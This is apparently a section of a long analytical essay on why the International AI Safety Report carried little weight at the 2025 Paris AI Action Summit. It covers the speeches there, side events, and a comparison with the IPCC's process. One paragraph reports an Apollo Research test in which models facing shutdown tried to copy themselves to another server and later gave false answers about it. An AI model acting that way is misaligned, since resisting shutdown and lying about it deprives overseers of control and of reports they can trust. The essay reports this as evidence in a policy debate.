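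Bengio's ten-minute slot came three hours later, at an event run by Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy, with Microsoft and the business group Impact AI. Bernard Cazeneuve, a former French prime minister, was due to speak just before him. The leaders had probably finished by then, since the European Commission had announced that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, would address the summit's closing session that morning. If so, what Bengio told the two roundtables came too late to inform the leaders' discussions.

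According to Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), he said that the report was "not of political nature", made no recommendations and set no priorities. He stressed that scientists disagree about how fast AI will advance, which explains much of their disagreement about the risks. He then gave his own opinions, as he had at ENS. He said that competition was pushing companies to put capabilities before safety, and that they lacked incentives to change, such as the threat of legal liability.

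An hour-long panel discussion followed. Denise Wong of Singapore's AI Safety Institute called the report a first step towards a global consensus on safety and testing. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, was also on the panel. According to the organisers' summary, the OECD, which had contributed to the report, would also contribute to future editions. This is the only known promise of further work on the report from any of these events.

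### Inside the Grand Palais

Plonk also chaired the panel McDermid spoke on at the summit itself. The other speakers were a Japanese vice-minister, a policy adviser from the think tank Interface, the head of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI and the head of research at the Canadian developer Cohere. McDermid wrote that they reached no firm conclusions but generally accepted that people working on frontier AI could learn from those who make other complex software safe. The same article describes Bengio's presentation in some detail, so McDermid would probably have mentioned it if this panel had also discussed the report. A contributor's presence on stage shows that the hosts did not exclude the people behind the report, but not that they gave time to its findings.

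There may have been another discussion of the report at the Grand Palais. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that talks on emerging security threats and on companies' safety frameworks took place "offsite", in hotels around Paris, while discussion of the report took place in "a back room". The contrast suggests that the room was in the summit venue, but none of the known programmes includes such a session, and he gives no time, speaker or organiser. If he meant a room in the Grand Palais, then some people at the summit did discuss the report, and his complaint is that it wasn't prominent enough.

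### Science first, then solutions and standards

The organisers' reasons for this arrangement are fairly clear from their press kit, in which they described science, solutions and standards as "public goods" that everybody should be able to use. The Bletchley summit had started to build a scientific consensus, and the Paris summit would turn to solutions and standards, partly so that countries did not end up with incompatible rules.

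The calendar followed the same order, with the science days first, then a forum "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence", and then the leaders' discussion of common action. A scientific review belonged with the science days, and a session on it for heads of government would have looked like going back to a stage the hosts considered well advanced.

The kit doesn't name the report, although the organisers credited the International Energy Agency, the OECD and UNESCO by name elsewhere. The phrase about the consensus begun at Bletchley almost certainly refers to the report. The organisers may have finished writing the kit before the final report was published on 29 January, but the interim report had been public for eight months.

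The hosts' order of work has some merit, because scientific agreement that AI carries risks does not by itself produce tests or safeguards. At Renaissance Numérique's event, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft similarly said that international norms had come together so quickly that they lacked detail on how to carry them out. But the hosts' approach treats the science as ready to build on. The UK government's launch announcement said more research was needed on subjects including how general-purpose AI models work internally and how to design them to behave reliably, and standards for safe AI depend on both. According to Renaissance Numérique, all the panellists, including Plonk and Crampton, agreed that the most pressing challenge was the lack of a global scientific consensus on the risks and on how to evaluate and reduce them. They also wanted harmonised technical standards, so they did not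 see building consensus and setting standards as competing tasks.

A blurb for a summit report on AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, offers another explanation. Its writer calls Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, which "looked to tools not rules". That describes the summit well, but the contrast with Bengio's report is wrong, because the report recommends no rules and contains a good deal on technical methods. The mistake is understandable because Bengio had called for regulation while presenting the report.

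### Did the summit sideline the report?

Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, made the harshest criticism, writing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that the summit "pushed the Report into one of many side events and ignored it completely". The programmes support part of this. Bengio's known engagements on 10 and 11 February were all side events, and no listed session in the forum or plenary was about the report. But the report featured at more than one side event, and Bengio's longest known slot was at a conference that French ministers opened and closed. "Ignored it completely" is a much better description of the Paris statement, which never mentions the report, than of the week as a whole.

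Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote more mildly for RUSI that the summit had "sidelined" the scientists behind the report. That is a fair description of the two days in the Grand Palais, but they also thought the side events had shown real progress in research on managing AI risks. At least one of those events had ministers in the building.

Alistair Knott makes the strongest claim about the report's lack of influence. In *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* (Knott, 2025), he told his audience that the report was meant to inform the discussion at Paris and that this "didn't happen". Nothing in the official programme contradicts him. He is wrong only if "the discussion at Paris" includes the panels that the Tony Blair Institute and Renaissance Numérique held, where people did discuss the report.

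Chappaz, however, praised the work of Bengio's team in the British government's announcement of 29 January, which also promised that the findings would "inform crucial discussions" at the summit. Both statements came before the summit, so they can show that the two governments wanted people to expect a role for the report, but not that it had one. Chappaz's appearance at the opening of the science conference is better evidence of support, because she was giving official backing to an event that had Bengio on its programme.

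techUK, the British technology trade body, put the publication of the report first among four developments that "came out of the summit". techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists it ahead of the $400 million public-interest AI initiative, a coalition on sustainable AI and the Paris statement. Britain had published the report twelve days before the summit opened, under the 2023 commission. The summit set the deadline, but the report would have come out whatever the French put on the programme.

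### The Trust in AI track

Australia's account carries more weight, because its officials sat on the steering committee and took part in the working groups. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) wrote that the Trust in AI track had focused on "improving institutional efforts" set up through the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Its examples were the network of AI safety institutes, the companies' safety commitments and the report, which it called by its earlier name. No other participating government is known to have said that the official preparations dealt with the report. The statement is evidence against the idea that the French had forgotten the report.

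"Improving" is vague, and the Australian account doesn't include what the officials proposed or decided. They may have talked about who should run future editions, since "institutional efforts" sounds more like the way governments organised the report than like its findings. The track had been meeting since the summer of 2024, when the writers were still at work, so its members could in principle have discussed the drafts, but under the rules commenting on drafts was the Expert Advisory Panel's job.

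In the press kit, the organisers promised that the track would produce deliverables on AI's effect on cyber security, serious risks from malicious use and the manipulation of information, along with a review of companies' existing voluntary commitments. The first three are central subjects of the report. Some events planned for the week also dealt with them. On 11 February the organisers planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cyber security experts would work through crises involving AI systems. The same afternoon, the OECD and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, were to hold a meeting on protecting information from manipulation.

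The review of company commitments is harder to find. McDermid's panel had the subject in its title, which partly counters Campos and Touzet's complaint that the programme left no room for companies to follow up on Seoul. However, when Wildeford praised new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, he referred readers to a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He noticed himself that the French company Mistral had not produced the framework it had promised.

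None of these activities is known to have used the report. Neither the organisers nor the participants described taking scenarios for a crisis exercise from its chapter on cyber attacks, or comparing company frameworks with its section on risk management, though both would have been possible. No known publication from the track cites the report or uses its findings.

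## What summit speakers said about the risks the report described

Bengio had no known speaking slot at the Grand Palais, so what leaders heard there about catastrophic risk depended on the other speakers. The six most important were Anne Bouverot, who opened the summit; its co-chairs, Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi; the US vice-president, JD Vance; the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen; and Zhang Guoqing, the Chinese vice-premier who represented Xi Jinping. Macron did not mention the report in his first speech, nor did Modi, Vance or von der Leyen in theirs. Press and government accounts of the other speeches don't mention it either, though they could have left out a passing reference.

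| Speaker | Mentioned the report? | Risks raised that the report also covers | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouverot, 10 February | Not in press accounts | Environmental harm | Move on from science fiction to applications |
| Macron, 10 February | No | Copyright | Invest, and go faster |
| Macron, 11 February | Not in press accounts | Cyber threats, false information, privacy | Fair access for every country |
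| Modi | No | Bias, cyber security, deepfakes, jobs | Shared governance, and access for poorer countries |
| Vance | No | Propaganda and surveillance by hostile states | Opportunity, with little regulation |
| Von der Leyen | No | Safety, in general terms | European investment under one set of rules |
| Zhang | Not in official accounts | Security, in general terms | Development and security together |

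### Speeches about speed and access

Macron closed the first day with a speech to an audience that included many entrepreneurs and investors. He announced €109 billion of investment in France and offered the country's nuclear electricity to data centres, according to the official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He promised to approve projects the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge. "Let's rush," he said. He said France would keep protecting copyright, human creativity and children, but left "smart regulation" for the leaders to discuss the next day.

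On the second day, Macron asked for "just and open access" to AI for the whole planet and for protection against cyber threats and fake information, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). The report covers both dangers, but so did the plans for the summit's Trust in AI track, so the overlap isn't evidence that he had used the report. In her analysis for CSIS, Caroli noted that when Macron described the European model of AI, he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which the EU had built its policy on since 2020.

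Vance was blunter, opening with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and saying he had come to talk about opportunity (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). Later he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The full transcript, Vance's *Remarks* (2025), is a little milder, as he also said that this did not mean abandoning all safety concerns. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Vance also promised to stop hostile states from stealing American AI or using it for surveillance and propaganda. He therefore accepted that people misuse AI, but he did not discuss or dispute the evidence on biological weapons or loss of control.

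Of the six, only von der Leyen is known to have described the Paris meeting as a summit on AI safety. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said the earlier summits had "built a shared consensus that AI will be safe". That is fair if she meant a shared aim, but wrong as a statement of what experts believed, because the report describes serious risks and describes the methods for reducing them as immature. She defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, said that safety was in the interest of business, and promised to cut red tape.

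The report warns that competition may lead companies and governments to give risk management lower priority. Macron, Vance and von der Leyen all treated competition between countries as a reason to speed up.

Zhang's position is less clear. The State Council of China (2025) says he offered to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security", and CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) uses nearly the same wording. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the English summaries don't show whether he meant accidents, attacks or state security.

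Modi covered more of the report's subjects than the other five speakers. He spoke about biased systems, cyber security, disinformation, deepfakes and the fear of losing jobs. He also said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future. None of the others is known to have come as close to discussing loss of control. But Modi was reassuring his audience, and he did not discuss whether any evidence supported the worry.

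António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was more pessimistic than any of them. In his speech, as published by the United Nations, he asked whether the world was ready for the future, answered "No", and added that it might not even be ready for the present.

### Bouverot's remark about science fiction

Critics accused Bouverot of dismissing the risks, not just failing to mention them. Transformer's story on the leaked draft applied her phrases "science fiction" and "no evidence" to catastrophic risks in general. After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that she had dismissed *existential* risks and that this had "set the tone". Her known remarks were narrower than either article suggested.

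She used both phrases in an interview published shortly before the summit. The summit's agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, and she said about that possibility, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She used "a bit of a science fiction moment" to describe the mood at the Bletchley summit in late 2023, at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT. Neither remark was about biological or cyber attacks.

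Transformer may still have been right about her general outlook. In March 2024, a French government commission that she co-chaired delivered its recommendations on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that the commission's report "largely dismisses the risks as hype" on the most advanced models. The commission suggested that talk of such risks helped justify barriers that would protect the dominant AI firms from new competitors. Vance made almost the same argument in Paris, although the French worried about American firms in particular.

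Other remarks suggest that she did not dismiss the risks altogether. "We don't want to spend our time talking *only* about the risks," she said in an interview quoted by The News International (2025) (emphasis added), and she told French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks". Her position seems to have been roughly that the risks should be discussed and mitigated, but that loss of control is far-fetched.

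By the time of the summit, "science fiction" had become a slogan with a looser meaning. The French government's press kit promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records Bouverot telling French deputies on 5 February that the more people understand AI and experiment with it, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported that she opened the summit five days later by saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world of application". Both times, she was asking people to look at what AI does in hospitals and factories. She may also have been criticising the Bletchley summit, but she didn't say so.

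Campos and Touzet reported for RUSI that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Bouverot also drew this contrast, and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, had warned policymakers about science fiction, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape*. Taken literally, the banner was a good argument for discussing the report, the largest review of the science that governments had in front of them.

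In her opening speech, Bouverot also warned that AI's current environmental course was unsustainable, Milmo (2025) reported in *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit*. techUK noted that she cited Marie Curie on the need to understand things instead of fearing them.

### How the remark compares with the findings

The International AI Safety Report partly supports Bouverot on loss of control. If she meant that nobody had shown that the AI of February 2025 could escape human control, she was right. The report found broad agreement among experts that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted attention paid to it because the harm could be so severe.

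"No evidence" sounds like a claim about the risk as a whole, and that claim is too strong. The report describes modest progress in abilities that an AI system would probably need to escape control, such as operating computers on its own and finding ways around human oversight. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, put several leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some later gave false answers about it. The copying attempts failed and the scenario was artificial, so the experiment did not show that a real escape was possible, but it is evidence of behaviour that would matter a great deal in a more capable system.

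Transformer's wider version of the claim would flatly contradict the report. The report presented evidence that some existing models could give guidance on reproducing known biological and chemical weapons, and that some could find and exploit certain weaknesses in software. It said that how much this would help a real attacker was uncertain. But the hosts do not seem to have thought these dangers imaginary, because they had asked the Trust in AI track to work on cyber security and malicious use.

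Much of the disagreement between Bouverot and Bengio is about the burden of proof. She wanted evidence of a risk before giving it time at a summit. He argued before the summit that the possible harm from loss of control was severe enough to justify precautions without a scientific consensus. He maintained this view in an interview with UN News (2026), saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm and pointing to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour. The report describes the choice between acting early and waiting for more proof as the evidence dilemma and doesn't resolve it, so somebody could accept every finding and still agree with Bouverot about the summit's agenda.

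Her position is weaker on the use of scientific consensus. In the same pre-summit interview, she said that the organisers wanted to work from "the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". The report was the obvious source for this, and it also covered the disagreements. However, the official record of her hearing before the deputies, a week after publication, does not mention the report.

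Of the six speakers, Bouverot doubted that loss of control was urgent, Vance objected to safety as a theme, and the other four mostly talked about other subjects. None is known to have rejected the report's findings, for example by saying that current models can't help anyone plan a biological attack.

### The case for a different agenda

The best defence of the speakers starts with the countries represented at the summit, most of which have no company building the most advanced models and no institute that could test them. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) counts participants from more than 100 countries, though not all of them sent leaders. CGTN's caption to the official photograph mentions heads of state and government and other senior representatives from more than 30.

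Bouverot had made this argument well before the summit. In a July 2024 podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024), she said that people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia needed to hear that they could take part in AI, with help to get computing power, data and practical training. She said this was the "very loud and clear message" from her travels. She suggested that hardly anyone outside the field would care about a summit on frontier models and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Most people would want to know what AI could do about cancer, schools and the climate. She also expected AI to change about 80 per cent of jobs, which would mean retraining people and negotiating with unions.

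The deputies' questions on 5 February suggest that she had judged her own public correctly. Twenty members questioned her and the two other witnesses about national sovereignty, energy, jobs, data centres, schools and racial bias, and one asked whether an ethics committee could limit the use of AI in weapons. Nobody asked about loss of control. This was only one hearing in one country, though, and politicians, like anyone, can overlook a risk.

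Defenders can also point out that critics of the Bletchley summit had made the opposite complaint. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought that talk of existential risk had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked during that summit whether it is not existential for an old man when he loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. These criticisms gave the Paris summit's host good reason to widen the agenda.

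A commentary in Tech Policy Press goes further and welcomes the end of "AI safety" as a theme. It argues that the phrase had always implied machines escaping human control. It says politicians adopted the phrase because it was vague enough to cover real problems, such as cyber security and disinformation, while also placating people who feared extinction. On this view, governments lose nothing by dropping the phrase if they address the real problems by name.

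Bengio said in Paris that the report set no priorities, and a summit need not follow one document's agenda. Bouverot also wanted to build on the earlier work on safety. She said in the podcast that the summit should review the companies' existing promises instead of collecting new ones, turn voluntary promises into standards, and make more test results public.

But this defence fits some speakers much better than others. Modi talked about access for poorer countries, as did Macron on the second day. Macron's first speech was mainly about investment in France, and von der Leyen's was mainly about Europe's place in the race. OpenAI executives told Axios, in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in building huge data centres than in safety. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the public speeches support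 the claim, and much of the summit focused on money instead of catastrophic risk.

Access and safety also conflict less than the defence implies. Having no AI industry does not protect a country from an engineered disease or a cyberattack on its hospitals. Bengio said before the summit that he completely embraced the aim of spreading AI's benefits more widely. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, suggested that countries receiving help with AI could commit to good safety practices in return.

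### Bengio's verdict

The AI for Good blurb described the report as out of step with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". It also credited the report with recognising the importance of open source, which Bouverot and von der Leyen were both promoting. In the post quoted by Axios, Bengio wrote that "science shows" major risks are close enough to deserve far more attention from world leaders, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

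These two views mostly address different issues. In that post, Bengio complained that people with the power to act on the risks paid them too little attention, not that there were too few rules. Leaders could have taken the risks seriously with tools alone, for example by paying for better tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

Bengio went further than the International AI Safety Report, which recorded deep disagreement about how soon the worst risks might arrive and left governments to decide what to do. His phrase "science shows" fairly summarises the evidence that existing models could assist some attacks, but it overstates the case for loss of control, since some of the experts consulted thought the whole scenario implausible. He was entitled to judge that leaders must act within a certain time, but that judgement was his own, and a government could read the report carefully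 and disagree.

Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, told Axios she was confident that important conversations about safety were taking place, even if the official results brought no tangible progress. Christy Hoffman of the UNI Global Union prepared a speech for the first day warning that AI would displace many millions of workers within five years. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the biggest risk "could be missing out".

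Finlay was probably right about the conversations, given the panels and side events that week. Bengio was talking about world leaders, and most of their speeches support him. Vance said he would not discuss safety, Macron left discussion of regulation to the second day, and Modi mentioned the fear of superior machines only to reassure people about it.

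## How the report's design affected its weight with governments

The French hosts' priorities largely explain why the report was missing from the Paris statement and the leaders' speeches. But the report was also easy to leave out, partly because of how Britain and Bengio designed it. Bengio, on his website, and the UK government, when it announced the report's guiding principles, both named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments have climate science assessed, as an inspiration. Like the report, the IPCC's assessments review existing research and leave policy to governments. The big difference is that governments have to agree to the IPCC's main conclusions, while none had to agree to Bengio's.

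### No policy recommendations

The UK government's rules of February 2024 required the report to be "neutral on policy issues". This let governments that disagree about regulation support the same review. Clara Chappaz could co-sign the foreword without committing France to regulation. If Bengio's team had recommended licences for developing the largest models, for example, some governments would have had a reason to dispute the science as well as the policy.

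The report's design made it harder to use in a summit statement, because such statements consist largely of government commitments and the report proposed none. A negotiator who wanted the Paris statement to address biological attacks could have found plenty of evidence in the report, but would have had to devise the commitment.

The report's neutrality on policy probably mattered less than it seems. The IPCC is also neutral in principle, but Geden (2025), a working paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, describes how it helps to legitimise particular courses of action. The ministers in Seoul had also taken note of the interim report, which made no recommendations.

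The report made no recommendations, but even this did not give it a reliable reputation for neutrality. Free Malaysia Today described it as pushing for tighter regulation. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, refers to the report's "executive summary and recommendations", although he had clearly read it closely. IISD made the same mistake about the 2026 edition in its headline, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Bengio's own calls for regulation contributed to this impression, and it is hard to describe a method that reduces a risk without seeming to recommend it.

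### Who had the last word

Governments take part in nearly every stage of the IPCC's work, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Appointed scientists, mainly using peer-reviewed research | Writers appointed by Bengio, also using research without peer review |
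| Review | Experts, then experts and governments, then governments alone | Government nominees, companies and civil society |
| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line | Bengio decided |
| Disagreement | Governments negotiate until they reach consensus | Nominees could add a footnote or a note in an appendix |
| Time | Five to seven years for a full assessment | About fifteen months |

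Line-by-line approval applies only to the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Scientists write the much longer full report, and some of them join the delegates in the approval session to settle the summary's wording. By the end, 195 member governments have consented to every sentence of the summary. Geden writes that countries usually don't question the approved summary at UN climate talks, which also run on consensus. A delegate who tries can expect others to point out that his own government approved it.

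The process is slow, and it can soften the findings. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has been too optimistic about the effects of climate change to reach a compromise. They think the risk of softening is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for example when authors have to estimate how likely a future scenario is. Loss of control is such a scenario, and governments that wanted to attract AI companies would have had good reason to ask for milder wording.

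Being able to update the report quickly also mattered. When OpenAI announced its o3 results after the writing had stopped, Bengio could add a note about them at the front of the report within weeks because he didn't need thirty governments to approve the note.

But his control over the text also meant that no government was responsible for any of it. The disclaimer says that the report doesn't represent the views of any government, the chair, or any individual contributor. Guillaume Avrin, France's nominee, had access to the drafts, but this didn't commit the French government to any of the text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) was more explicit about the limits of the nominees' role, stating that they gave "technical feedback only".

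### "Welcome" or "note" at Katowice

A dispute at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, shows how much weight a government's approval of a report carries in a negotiation. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a report on global warming of 1.5 °C (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018). The IPCC's member governments approved the report's summary in South Korea in October 2018. Two months later, one of the conference's technical bodies had to agree on what to say about the report.

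At UN climate talks, the poorer countries, small island states, the Europeans and many others wanted to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5C of warming. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait wanted only to "note" it. According to Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks*, delegates argued for two and a half hours without agreeing. The body needed consensus, so these four countries could block the word "welcome".

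The State Department said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", which the United States had not given. Yet the Americans and the Saudis had dropped their objections to the summary in October, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. In a statement published in REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), the American delegate said that approving a summary did not imply endorsing its specific findings, and that the United States had made this clear at the October session. In its closing decision a week later, the conference welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use it, without endorsing its findings.

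Approval does not bind a government that is determined to back out, but it makes backing out more embarrassing. The four governments had to object openly to a report whose summary they had allowed to pass, in front of countries that were angry about the objection and journalists who reported it.

Negotiators at the Katowice climate conference tried and failed to agree on even a friendly sentence about the 1.5 °C report. The Paris summit produced no such sentence about the AI safety report either, but there is no sign that anybody there tried. The climate conference had asked for the 1.5 °C report and had to reach conclusions on it as an agenda item. The Paris summit had inherited a report that Britain had commissioned, and no rule required the French to present it to anyone.

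In Katowice, four governments could block a text by withholding their consent, while in Paris the governments that disliked the statement didn't sign it and the rest went ahead. A few objectors therefore could not have kept the International AI Safety Report out of the Paris statement if the hosts had insisted on mentioning it. The United States also offered in Katowice to note the climate report and thank the scientists, which is more than the Paris statement did for the AI report.

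This suggests that the lack of a body obliged to receive the AI report may have limited its weight with governments more than the lack of line-by-line approval did. Pouget and colleagues describe a UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation whose drafts governments review but do not approve. Its reports gain standing because the General Assembly acknowledges them in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing the economic benefits of the technology. Still, the committee shows that scientists can have the final say on a report that governments are not free to ignore.

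### Length and hedging

Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice-minister, made the best-known complaint about the report's length when she told Bengio, on a panel they shared, that she had not finished reading it. The BBC described this as poking fun at him. Neither the BBC nor Tsinghua CISS recorded a reply from him about the length.

The report has 298 pages, nearly 70 of which list its 1,366 references. Two pages of key findings and a ten-page executive summary come before the main text, so a busy minister could read those twelve pages quickly and did not need to read the whole report.

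That only helped people who read English. The UK government added translations of the executive summary on 18 February, a week after the summit ended, according to the update log on its publication page. A full version existed earlier in at least one other language, since Fu mentioned a Chinese translation. But for a summit with participants from more than a hundred countries, the summary should have been translated first, and having it ready would not have affected anybody's independence.

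A long report can still matter in a negotiation. The IPCC's 1.5 °C report was about 1,000 pages long, according to Rappler, and diplomats still spent an evening arguing about one verb. Few of them are likely to have read all of it, but their governments had already negotiated the summary, so someone in each capital should have known what was in it. Officials outside the AI report's panel had no such reason to learn even its ten-page summary. Bengio's team shortened the next edition to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

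The report's hedging also made it harder for governments to use. In his note on o3, for example, Bengio wrote that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". That was honest, but it is of little use to a head of government writing a speech.

The rules required this caution. Writers had to say where experts agreed, where and why they disagreed, and what the limits of the evidence were. The contributors included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could end in catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for doubting such predictions. A confident forecast would have misrepresented one side or the other. The range of contributors also made the report much harder to dismiss as the work of alarmists.

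Readers who thought loss of control was far-fetched could therefore find experts in the report who agreed with them. This may have weakened the case for discussing loss of control in Paris, but it can't explain the silence there about biological and cyber attacks, where the report had evidence about existing models.

### A British secretariat

Of the ten secretariat staff named in the report, eight worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute and two at Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. The report is Crown copyright, has a research series number from the British science department, and gives that department's email address for enquiries. A diplomat who picked it up in Paris could reasonably have taken it for a British paper with foreign contributors.

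This arrangement had advantages. The team produced the interim report in about six months, and Bengio thanked Britain for its practical support and for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence". Pouget and colleagues call the institute's expertise "a significant boon" and doubt that the UN could easily match it.

They also object that Britain "unilaterally established the procedures" for the report. The UK government says the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed them. Both could be true, because Britain published the rules alongside the list of panel members, who may have accepted a finished text.

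The secretariat also had some chance to influence the content, because it advised Bengio on whom to appoint and coordinated the edits. No published critic claims that British officials used this position to change a finding. The appearance of British ownership was probably the bigger problem, because it left other governments with little stake in the report. Britain was the obvious country to defend the report in Paris, but it refused to sign the summit statement and did not mention the report when it did so.

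A report from one government can still have influence abroad. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and published in 2006 and the UN used in its own work. But Nicholas Stern openly argued that governments should act early on climate change because it would cost less than waiting. The AI report offered no comparable one-sentence recommendation.

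### Criticism of the scope and the evidence

Pouget and colleagues published the fullest criticism of the design in August 2024, when only the interim report was out. They pointed out that a review of general-purpose AI leaves out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. The report covered risks but not benefits, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. Its writers could use only published sources, so they could not consider companies' confidential data or hear from the public. The critics called these limits "inevitable compromises" for such an urgent project. One of the critics, Kwan Yee Ng, was also one of the report's writers, and another, Claire Dennis, is listed among the secretariat staff in the final report.

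They warned that a narrow focus on advanced AI's risks could frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology, such as China and France. Without those countries' support, they wrote, the findings might not lead to much action. Six months later, France hosted a summit that closely reflected this worry about missing out.

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, had raised a related worry in May 2024. In the only dissenting view printed in the interim report, he called the report's tone "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anybody did, which could undermine the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on human rights assessments and regulation. The final report's table of contents lists no section for dissenting views, though members could have dissented in footnotes.

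In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio defended limiting it to general-purpose AI as "the right decision". He admitted that the team had covered some important issues only briefly, and said he had kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited companies and civil society to send evidence, and promised more on the environment and on the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't. The team kept at least the first promise, expanding the environmental section from at most two pages to about eleven, slightly longer than the section on loss of control. The writers also put an asterisk beside references that came mainly from AI companies, so readers could see where the evidence depended on the industry.

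Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, published a more basic objection on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit. He works on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, the organisations that run it and the rules they follow. Dobbe argued that a model can't be safe by itself, and that even a reliable model can still be used unsafely in a hospital, so he wasn't surprised that the report found serious limits in the available technical methods. He called safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". He credited Bengio's team with recognising system safety in the main text, but complained that they left it out of the executive summary.

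Bengio is not known to have replied. One possible defence is that the measures Dobbe wanted, such as changes to organisations and their incentives, come close to policy, on which the writers had to stay neutral under the rules. But they could have assessed such measures without recommending any, as they did with technical methods and as the IPCC does when it reviews ways of limiting climate change.

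Dobbe also complained that the report does not explain how its authors chose the risks or whether the list is complete. The rules and the interim foreword give only a partial answer. Bengio had the final say on scope and thanked the panel for helping to shape it, but readers can't tell why a particular risk was included. Dobbe is right that this is a gap, especially in a report whose overview governments are meant to trust.

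A broader scope probably would not have changed much in Paris. Dobbe linked system safety to public-interest AI, one of the summit's main themes, so his version might have interested the hosts a little more. But the report already had chapters on jobs and the environment, and the hosts still did not cite it.

### What a different design could have changed

Government approval of a short summary is the change most likely to have made a difference in Paris. France would have agreed to every line before hosting the summit, so leaving the summary out of the summit statement would have needed an explanation. The writers' independence was therefore the report's most serious handicap at the summit, but it also protected the findings. Donald Trump took office nine days before publication, and it is hard to imagine his officials and China's agreeing on a paragraph about loss of control quickly enough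 to be useful.

A looser voting rule might have given the report more weight with governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council amend that panel's reports if two-thirds of the council approved each change. No single government could then block a finding, but a large enough group still could, so the scientists would lose some independence in exchange for political support.

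The ban on recommendations did more good than harm, because it kept governments with very different policies involved and made the report only somewhat less useful to negotiators. The hedging was also worthwhile, for similar reasons. The missing translations and the British branding had no such benefit, and Britain could have fixed both without changing the text.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single report could be fast, independent and politically binding at once. They proposed two reports, a slow one that governments help to write and an annual one that scientists control. Governments at the Paris summit had only the second kind.

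## The report's mandate and later editions after Paris

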